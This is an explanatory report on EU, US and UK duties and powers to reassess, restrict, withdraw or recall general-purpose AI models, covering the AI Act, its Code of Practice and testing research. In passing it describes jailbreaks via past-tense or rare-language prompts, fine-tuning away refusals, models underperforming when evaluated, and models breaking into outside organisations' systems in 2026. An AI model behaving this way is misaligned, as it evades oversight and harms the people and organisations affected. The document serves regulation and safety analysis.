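# Legal duties and government powers to reassess, restrict or recall general-purpose AI models

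## What it means to reassess, restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, from drafting letters to writing software, and companies can build it into many products. Its provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Before release, the large providers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They train the models to refuse harmful requests and add other safeguards, then release a model if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

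Risk assessments of AI models are sometimes wrong. Users, outside researchers or the provider's own staff may find that a model can do more than the tests showed, or that its safeguards fail more easily than expected. By then the model may have millions of users, and other companies may have built products on it. Someone has to reassess the risk and perhaps restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law determines who must do this and who can compel them, but it is hard to follow without knowing how assessments go wrong and what exactly can be withdrawn or recalled.

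### Why assessments go out of date

A test result depends on both the model and the test conditions, such as the wording of the instructions, the tools the model could use, and how long it could work. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing configuration if it leaves out those conditions. After release, the group trying out configurations grows from a fairly small number of testers to everyone with an account.

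Much of what users discover comes from the "scaffold" or "harness" that developers put around a model, meaning extra programs that let it plan, use tools and keep track of a long task. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) changed only the scaffold and compared results on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. One of Anthropic's Opus models got 56% of the harder questions right with the worst scaffold and 84% with the best. More capable models were no less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects similar figures for repairing real software faults. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 52.8% of them with a minimal harness and 63.2% with a fuller set of tools, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, fixed 64.9% with the minimal harness. Better tools therefore seem to have helped nearly as much as a new model, though the comparison is rough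 because the test settings do not always match.

People also learn to use a model better. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two trials in medical diagnosis. In the first, doctors using conventional resources scored only 2 percentage points below doctors with access to GPT-4, but 16 points below GPT-4 alone. The follow-up used the same cases, but the doctor and the model assessed each case separately before the model combined their assessments. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The paper attributes the improvement to the new workflow, since the model had not changed.

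The best measurements concern how computation affects what a model can do. Current models work through a hard problem in many steps, and testers cap how much of this work they will pay for, counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, varied the cap on its own cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. One recent model had a horizon of around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and around four hours with 50 million.

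A provider who had tested that model only at the lower cap would have understated its ability about sixfold. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours to fourteen. AISI also estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its simulated network attack, and no model it tested could do so with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI explained elsewhere that without the low cap, the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a time horizon. But a score that is still rising when the tokens run out is only a lower bound. As the price of tokens falls, many more people can also afford an effort that only a rich organisation could afford at release, even if the model itself has not changed.

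Extra computation helps much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models given far larger computing budgets than published tests usually allow. Scores rose by 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, and by 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge. They rose by only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning with its own scale. The FrontierMath figure comes from twelve problems, and the spread around it is almost as large as the gain. AISI finds that more computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. This complicates risk assessment, because breaking into computers is one of the abilities that worry governments most.

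Users can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a hospital's X-ray images. Some providers offer this as a service, and anyone with the equipment can do it to a model they have downloaded. Fine-tuning can add a skill, stop the model refusing some requests or do unintended damage. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a provider who looked only at benchmarks would have missed the problem.

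Safeguards can fail even when a model has not been retrained. Researchers have got past a model's refusals by putting a harmful request into the past tense, and writing the request in a language that is rare in the training data sometimes works too. Tests also miss some problems because nobody can test every use that millions of people will think of. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. It is not clear that testing is catching up. A November 2026 update from the independent evaluator METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

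An assessment can also overestimate risk. Benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a model is in real work, and a danger that looked serious in the laboratory may turn out to require skills or equipment that few people have. A reassessment may therefore lead the provider to loosen a safeguard.

### The model and the product

GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product (in legal language, an AI system) that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Some of those components are for safety, such as filters that block harmful requests or answers.

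The right remedy depends on whether the fault lies in the model or in a product built on it. If a product's filter is faulty, the product's maker can repair it without changing the model. A fault in the model itself may affect every product built on it, including products from companies that had no part in the original assessment. Removing the model would then interrupt all of those products at once, including harmless ones.

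A risk measured in one setting may also be far larger or smaller in another. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary experiments by OpenAI on a model's tendency to break into computers outside the scope of its task. When the model ran with the software and instructions of a real product, that tendency could fall more than a hundredfold from its level in the research set-up. This result is more reassuring about the product than about the model, because another company that builds on the model may supply different software and instructions.

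### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on computers controlled by the provider or a company working with it. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers, but they don't get a copy of the model. The provider can correct a fault for everyone at once, close a customer's account, or switch the model off.

Anybody can download and run an open-weight model. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds, and anyone who has them can use the model without the developer's knowledge. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that nobody can recall such a model after release and that users can get round its built-in safeguards. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can keep a copy or find a reposted one. The developer can publish a safer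 version but cannot make anyone install it.

The line between hosted and open-weight models is blurred. Companies also host open-weight models, and shutting down one such service does not affect copies elsewhere. A hosted model whose weights were stolen would be in much the same position as an open-weight one, perhaps with fewer safeguards, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. They also estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. If a gap of that size persists, a downloadable model may have the same dangerous ability within months of a hosted model being switched off for it.

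### Four responses

Suppose that a company sells an electric heater and customers begin to report scorched plugs.

Reassessing the heater means testing it again and judging its safety in light of the reports. Nothing changes yet for the people who own one. Reassessing an AI model means repeating the tests with better tools, more computation or the trick that a user has discovered, and then deciding whether the risk is still acceptable.

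Restriction means limiting who may use a product, where, or for what, while it stays available to others. The company might keep selling the heater to builders but not to households. OpenAI did something similar with its model GPT-5.6 before the full release on July 9, 2026. *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI at first gave access only to "trusted partners", to allow time to assess the model's capabilities.

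Withdrawal stops further supply. Shops stop selling the heater, but the ones already in people's homes stay in use. Withdrawal differs from holding a product back before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to the CBS News report *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Holding a model back is much easier, because no customers depend on it yet and no copies are in circulation.

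A recall reaches the people who already have the product. The company asks for the heaters back, or sends an electrician to disable them.

Withdrawing a hosted model often has the same effect as recalling it, since a provider that switches off its servers ends both new supply and existing use. The two differ only if the provider closes the model to new customers but keeps serving existing ones. They differ much more for an open-weight model, because the developer can stop offering the download in an afternoon but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded. The EU's AI Act has its own legal definitions of both terms.

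### Duties, powers and fines

A landlord has a duty to keep a gas boiler safe, whether or not anyone from the authorities ever visits. An inspector has the power to order the landlord to disconnect the boiler, but this power requires nothing of the landlord until the inspector uses it.

A legal system can oblige a provider to keep reassessing its model without giving any official the authority to have the model switched off. It might also let an official ban a model that the provider had no obligation to re-examine, in which case the official would have to learn of the danger some other way. That is difficult because providers know what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this never becomes public. An authority may therefore learn of a problem too late for its power to remove the model to be of much use.

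Governments can also ask a company to restrict a model. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the request of the US government, according to Hiscott and colleagues. A request can work quickly, but only while the company is willing to comply.

A regulator that can fine a provider but cannot order a model's removal has to rely on the fine to persuade the provider to act, and the model stays in use until the provider does. Fines also usually punish someone for breaking a rule, but a model can prove dangerous even when no rule was broken. The provider may have tested it honestly, with the best methods of the day, and missed something. The regulator may then have no grounds for a fine, while the model remains in use. A provider that fears a fine still has a reason to test more carefully beforehand and to act without waiting for an order.

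An authority that can order removal has to decide how much evidence to wait for. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". If the authority acts early, it may impose a measure that does no good, but if it waits for proof, it may leave people exposed to the harm. The work on testing budgets makes the dilemma harder, because a low score from a test run on a small budget is weak evidence that a model is safe.

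The European Union's AI Act contains an express power to withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, which neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has. In June 2026, however, the government of the United States, where 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 were developed, used an export-control order to take two Anthropic models offline. The United Kingdom can cut off online services, including some AI chatbots, so it can act against a product even where it has no power over the underlying model.

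## Which models the EU duties cover, and when

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides general-purpose AI models into those "with systemic risk" and those without. Every provider that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model. Only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The duty to reassess a released model therefore depends on its class, which Articles 51 and 52 determine.

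Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it bases its enforcement on the guidelines. They explain the Act as it stood before the July 2026 amendment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that amendment postpones duties for high-risk AI systems, prohibits systems that generate certain sexual material and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies. None of these changes affects how models are classified.

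### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

A model enters the class of models with systemic risk as soon as it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission does not tie this standard to a fixed level of ability, and expects it to rise as models improve.

Comparing models' abilities takes time and is open to dispute, so Article 51(2) also sets a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities.

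The provider must then notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. The notice can therefore arrive before there is a finished model to test. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking compute during and after training, in case later work takes the model over it.

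With its notice, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, but it must prove this. The European Commission wants benchmark results, measured or forecast, and advises providers to add details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the systemic-risk class. In the Commission's view, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests still poses the risk, and the refusals count only as a way of reducing it.

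The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to be seriously incomplete or wrong. Suppose a company persuades the Commission in March that its model is well behind the leaders, and in June users build a scaffold that lets the model match them. The company would probably have to notify the Commission of the new results, and the Commission could reverse its decision.

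The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must find, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. As adopted in 2024, the annex lists the number of parameters (the model's weights), the quality or size of the training data, training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. It also lists benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use. The remaining criteria, which concern reach, are the number of registered end users and the effect on the EU market. That effect is presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

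User numbers become clear only after release, so designation suits a model that turns out to matter more than expected. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. If a provider should have notified the Commission but did not, its duties run from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may also fine it.

Under Article 52(5), a provider whose model was designated under the Annex XIII criteria can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months, if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. A provider whose model is covered through the compute presumption submits its arguments with the original notice.

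### Counting to 10²⁵

For many language models, a simple formula estimates training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula uses 6 because, for each token of text, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

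Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the threshold. If the provider then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ operations to teach the model to solve problems and use tools, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

The European Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which multiply the number of chips by running time, peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. By its figures for Nvidia's H100, a common chip, 10²⁵ operations would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips. Either method may be off by as much as 30%, so a model estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ operations could be above the 10²⁵ threshold.

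Whether a model reaches the threshold can depend on which compute the provider leaves out. As a rule, the provider should count all the compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including compute spent generating private training data that it later discards. It need not count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Suppose the parent took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the smaller model took 5 × 10²⁴. The smaller model may have inherited much of the parent's ability, but its own count is only half the threshold. Any private text that the parent generated for the smaller model's training would add to that count.

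### Does the threshold still find the right models?

A compute threshold works well if ability rises with compute, but less well if developers learn to do more with the same amount. Anthropic released some evidence on this in December 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from an article by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, many took "considerably less", and the figures include the later stages of training. One reply there points out that the statement covers most Claude models, not all, so the largest may have used more.

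The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in models' ability to better algorithms. McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss some capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, the figure already in the AI Act, and it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models.

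This is good evidence for preferring a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to one of 10²⁶, but weaker evidence that 10²⁵ will remain adequate. A model trained with under 10²⁶ operations is less than ten times over the EU's threshold, if it is over it at all. If, for illustration, better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations today could be matched with 3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁵ in two. After that, other companies could reproduce it without triggering the presumption.

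A model that equals the most advanced ones belongs in the systemic-risk class even if its training fell below the compute threshold, at 8 × 10²⁴ operations for example. Its provider would have no duty to notify the European Commission, however, because the Commission recognises only two triggers for notice: reaching the compute threshold, and a large enough modification of a model already presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission would have to learn of the model some other way, and might then designate it.

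Another difficulty is that the definition is relative. By the time a small company can cheaply reproduce today's best model, the leading developers will probably have built better ones. The copy may then no longer rank among "the most advanced models", even though it would be just as good at breaking into computers as the original was. The Commission could still consider designating it, but that also requires comparing it with the most advanced models.

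The Commission can adjust the threshold or add benchmarks and other indicators through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, but a better indicator is hard to find. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) examines pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that later teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. The EU's compute count does include that stage. Neither measure accounts for the larger token budgets and better tools that can raise a model's performance after release.

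### One model over its life

Companies constantly update their models, so a duty to keep assessing a model depends on when an update counts as a new model. The European Commission defines a model's lifecycle broadly. It begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage in which the model acquires its general abilities from a huge body of data, and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release.

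A provider that renames its chatbot model and improves its coding skills therefore still has the same model in law, as long as both versions come from the same pre-training run. It must keep the documentation up to date and continue to assess systemic risk. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that earlier working documents would have treated a provider's own changes as a distinct model once these used more than a third of the original training compute. Under the final version, providers do not need a new set of documentation for each major update, but it is also harder for them to argue that a problem found in an earlier version is unrelated to the current one.

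### When another company changes the model

The one-third test still applies to other companies. A hospital software firm that fine-tunes someone else's model, for example, becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model in the example above, which took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.7 × 10²⁴.

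If the firm cannot know or estimate the original figure, as is often the case, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications came near these levels in 2025.

A firm whose changes to a model without systemic risk exceed the threshold has to document only those changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one has high-impact capabilities too. The firm must then notify the Commission and meet the full duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

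The Commission justifies the one-third figure partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. That suggests the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. But a small modification can do great harm, since weakening a model's refusals takes only a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Under the compute test, the person who made that modification would normally fall outside the provider's duties. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, though it would be departing from its own rule of thumb.

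### Models released before August 2025

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Under Article 111(3), providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission applies this later date to an older model throughout its lifecycle. It also takes a broad view of what counts as one model, so a version released in 2026 seems to benefit from the 2027 deadline if it comes from a pre-training run whose first product was on sale before August 2025. A competitor that released a newly pre-trained model in September 2025 had to comply from release. If a model was already in training on 2 August 2025 but due for release later, the Commission expected to be notified within two weeks of that date.

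Providers of the older models do not have to retrain them where retraining is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each such case.

### Models in internal use or under test

Companies often use a model internally before they release it, and some models are never released. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Whether the Act covers such models became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations' systems. OpenAI's report on its incident, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), says an "internal-only research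 model" had the broadest confirmed role.

Article 2(1)(a) supports the argument that the Act does not cover general-purpose models before they are placed on the market. The Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

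Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Braun, Vallery and colleagues, 2025) states without qualification that the Act does not cover research models before market release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, October 2026) reported that lawyers were making this argument about that summer's incidents.

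The case for coverage relies heavily on recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Staff can do little with bare weights, so a company that gives its engineers a new model usually gives them a system with tools and permissions attached. Pistillo argues that this step can bring the model within the Act. The European Commission also counts a model as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

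This side reads the exemption for science narrowly, because it requires a "sole purpose" and recital 25 keeps other AI systems under the Act even when people use them for research. Pistillo distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. A general-purpose model that writes code for a company's next commercial release would have trouble qualifying as purely scientific.

Supporters of coverage also point to the duty to assess systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, which the Commission says begins at pre-training. This argument seems weaker on its own, because it establishes what the provider of a covered model must do before release, but not that the Act covers a model the provider never releases. Pistillo separates the two questions for this reason. Recital 97 has limits too, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. It also excludes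 purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

The testing exemption in Article 2(8) covers only activity before a model is placed on the market, so a company testing a model already on sale in the EU cannot easily rely on it. If the Commission is right that later versions count as the same model, the exemption would not cover tests of an unreleased update either.

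The Commission's position is much harder to defend for a newly pre-trained model that a company uses only in California and has never offered to anyone. Article 3(11) refers to own use "in the Union", and the company could argue that it has not used the model there. Yet companies often keep their most capable models in-house. Pistillo warns that excluding these models and the systems built on them could leave the Act covering weaker internal systems but not stronger ones.

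## The EU duty to keep assessing a model after release

Article 55(1) of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources. It must track serious incidents (events involving the model that lead to certain kinds of harm) and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattack.

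The article does not mention reassessment or set an interval for repeating tests. But a provider has to assess risks that may stem from the model's "use", which continues for as long as the model has users. A provider might argue that it forecast those risks before release and has nothing more to do.

The recitals make that answer hard to defend. According to the European Commission's published text of Recital 114, providers "should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks", partly by monitoring the model after release. It also calls for evaluations "in particular" before a model first goes on the market, which implies that some come later. Recital 110 explains that systemic risk can arise at any point in a model's life and depends on factors such as the tools the model can use and how easily someone can remove its guardrails. Both can change after release without the provider doing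 anything. Recital 115 also extends cybersecurity protection throughout the model's life, though only "if appropriate". These recitals add no new duty, but they explain a word already in the article.

The amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026).

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify how often a provider should test a model, when it should write to the AI Office or what it should do about a bad result. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice fills in most of this. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

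The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. However, under Recital 41 of the 2026 amending regulation (on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give providers a presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard requested by the Commission, would give them that presumption, and Article 55(2) lets providers rely on the Code only until such a standard is published. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU, as shown in a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

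A company could therefore, in theory, follow the Code and still breach the Act. It also seems possible for a company to miss one of the Code's deadlines without breaking the law, though this would weaken its easiest way of showing that it complies.

### The safety framework and routine checks

A signatory first writes a safety framework, a company-wide document that describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has met or will meet the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework might look like for an imaginary developer.

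The framework must define risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability, and outline the safeguards the company would need at each. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. If governments or other outsiders have a say in whether the company goes ahead with a model, the framework must describe how they influence that decision.

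The company reviews the framework at least every 12 months, starting from the model's release. The review covers any departures from the company's own rules and how it expects to develop and supply its models over the following year. The company must review the framework sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework no longer works or that the company is no longer following it. A near miss, a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not, can be sufficient grounds, even if it involved another company's similar model. The company gives the AI Office unredacted copies of the framework and every update within five business days of approving them.

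Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests, many of them automatic, at trigger points it has chosen in advance and justified in the framework. The Code suggests tying the trigger points to time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computation available when the model runs, or its "affordances", such as the tools it can reach. For example, a company might rerun an automated hacking test every two months and whenever it doubles the number of tokens customers can use on a task. If the results are worrying, the company has to investigate more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

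A full assessment means identifying the risks, analysing each one and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company adds safeguards and starts again. It may reuse any earlier work that still holds. Four risks are always on the list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- people losing the ability to direct or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
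- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The tests in a full assessment must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it would. A provider falls short of this standard if it tests the model with a poor scaffold while hackers use a good one. The tests must also match the way people will use the model, including its scaffold and tools, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Testers also need enough time and computation. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

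### Monitoring and outside testing

After release, a signatory must gather information that could show the risk is no longer acceptable or its report to the AI Office is out of date. The Code does not prescribe methods, but its examples include user feedback, rewards for finding faults, anonymous reporting channels, and watching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model. A signatory that runs its own products on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must monitor the model there too.

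Independent testers have a role in a full assessment and in the monitoring that follows. For a full assessment, the signatory must normally bring in qualified evaluators who do not depend on it financially or otherwise. It may go ahead without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as a further source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

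Once the model is on the market, the signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version it offers, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought (the intermediate text in which a model works through a problem). A tester who sees only the public version may learn that the model refuses to write malware, but not how well it would write malware if someone bypassed the refusal.

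The Code protects these evaluators against legal or technical retaliation if they respect conditions such as leaving private user data alone. The company can delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing the findings would increase the risk.

A company does not need either form of outside testing for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk.

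If the reference model proves more dangerous than the company thought, it may no longer qualify as a reference. The company then has six months to find another reference for each model it cleared by comparison or to assess that model fully, which is a long time if the same weakness affects all the models.

Samwald and colleagues define post-market monitoring as ending when the provider retires the model from the market. That makes sense for a hosted model, but it suggests that the provider of an open-weight model can stop monitoring once it removes the download, even while people still use their copies. The general duty to assess the model throughout its lifecycle may still apply, but the Code gives little guidance on what that would involve. The security measures for a model with private weights continue until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so taking a hosted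 model off the market does not end the duty to guard it against theft.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The Code leaves the provider to decide how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four listed risks, the provider must define measurable tiers, based at least on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must then explain how the tiers lead to a decision and justify why they keep the risk acceptable.

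A model that reaches a higher tier can still be acceptable. If the company has said that a model at that tier is acceptable with stronger safeguards, the decision depends on whether those safeguards are in place and work.

The decision must include a safety margin. The Code gives no figure for it, but the margin must be appropriate to the risk. It must also allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests failed to draw out its full ability, or that people get round the safeguards or switch them off. The company should consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

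The UK AI Security Institute's tests of one model at different token budgets show how large a margin may need to be. The model's time horizon was around 40 minutes at the lower budget and four hours at the larger one. If its provider had set a tier at three hours and tested only at the lower budget, the model would have seemed to fall short by a factor of more than four, yet anyone willing to pay for the larger budget could have pushed it past the tier. A provider that knows its tests stopped before scores levelled off can reasonably be expected to leave a larger margin than one that tested until they did.

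### When the Model Report must change

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report explaining to the AI Office why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report must give details of the safety margin and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold". For example, a company might write that its judgement depends on the model being unable to finish a simulated network attack, or on the company's filters stopping nearly all requests for help with malware.

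The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. Under Measure 7.6, such grounds include the following:

- One of the conditions that the company named in its report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation when it runs.
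- People are using the model differently, or companies are building it into different products, to a material extent.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, such as much better test methods or evidence that the old tests did not reflect real use.

These grounds are only examples, and others can count. The last one matters most for a model that has not changed, because a better testing method can show that the model was always more capable than the company believed. This is enough to require a new report.

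The time limit depends on who caused the change. If the company learns of a problem from outside, it should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it. If the company plans to make a change that requires an update, it must complete the new assessment and the updated report before users get the changed version. An AI company that plans to give its model control of a web browser must therefore test the model before launch, at least where the browser would materially undermine the old justification.

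Under a separate rule, the company must send the AI Office an updated report on the most capable models it has on the market at least every six months, even if no event has triggered one. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk.

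Under the exception for unchanged models, a provider that does not modify its hosted model could go without a six-monthly update. But Measure 7.6 mentions access to additional tools and increases in computation as ways a model's capabilities or affordances change. A provider would therefore find it hard to call a model unchanged if its customers now run it with much better tools.

A company must give the AI Office the first Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It must send each update within five business days of the update being "confirmed", which the Code defines as having received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. The five days may therefore begin weeks after the company discovered a problem. A planned change can also reach users shortly before the AI Office receives the updated report, because the company only has to complete the update, not submit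 it, before releasing the change.

If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 extra business days to deliver a report or an update, to avoid delaying a model's release. In that case, it must immediately provide an interim version that gives its reasons for going ahead and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. Companies may redact what they send to the AI Office only where national security law requires it. Under the Code, a company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a new model or a change to an existing one.

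### When the risk is no longer acceptable

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, supply or use a model, or keep supplying one it has already released, only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or if the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must act to make them acceptable before it proceeds.

The company must, "as necessary", keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it. The Code mentions changing licences and usage rules as ways to restrict a model. The company must also add safeguards or strengthen security, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. For a hosted model, the safeguards might include better filters, further training to refuse certain requests, or access for vetted customers only.

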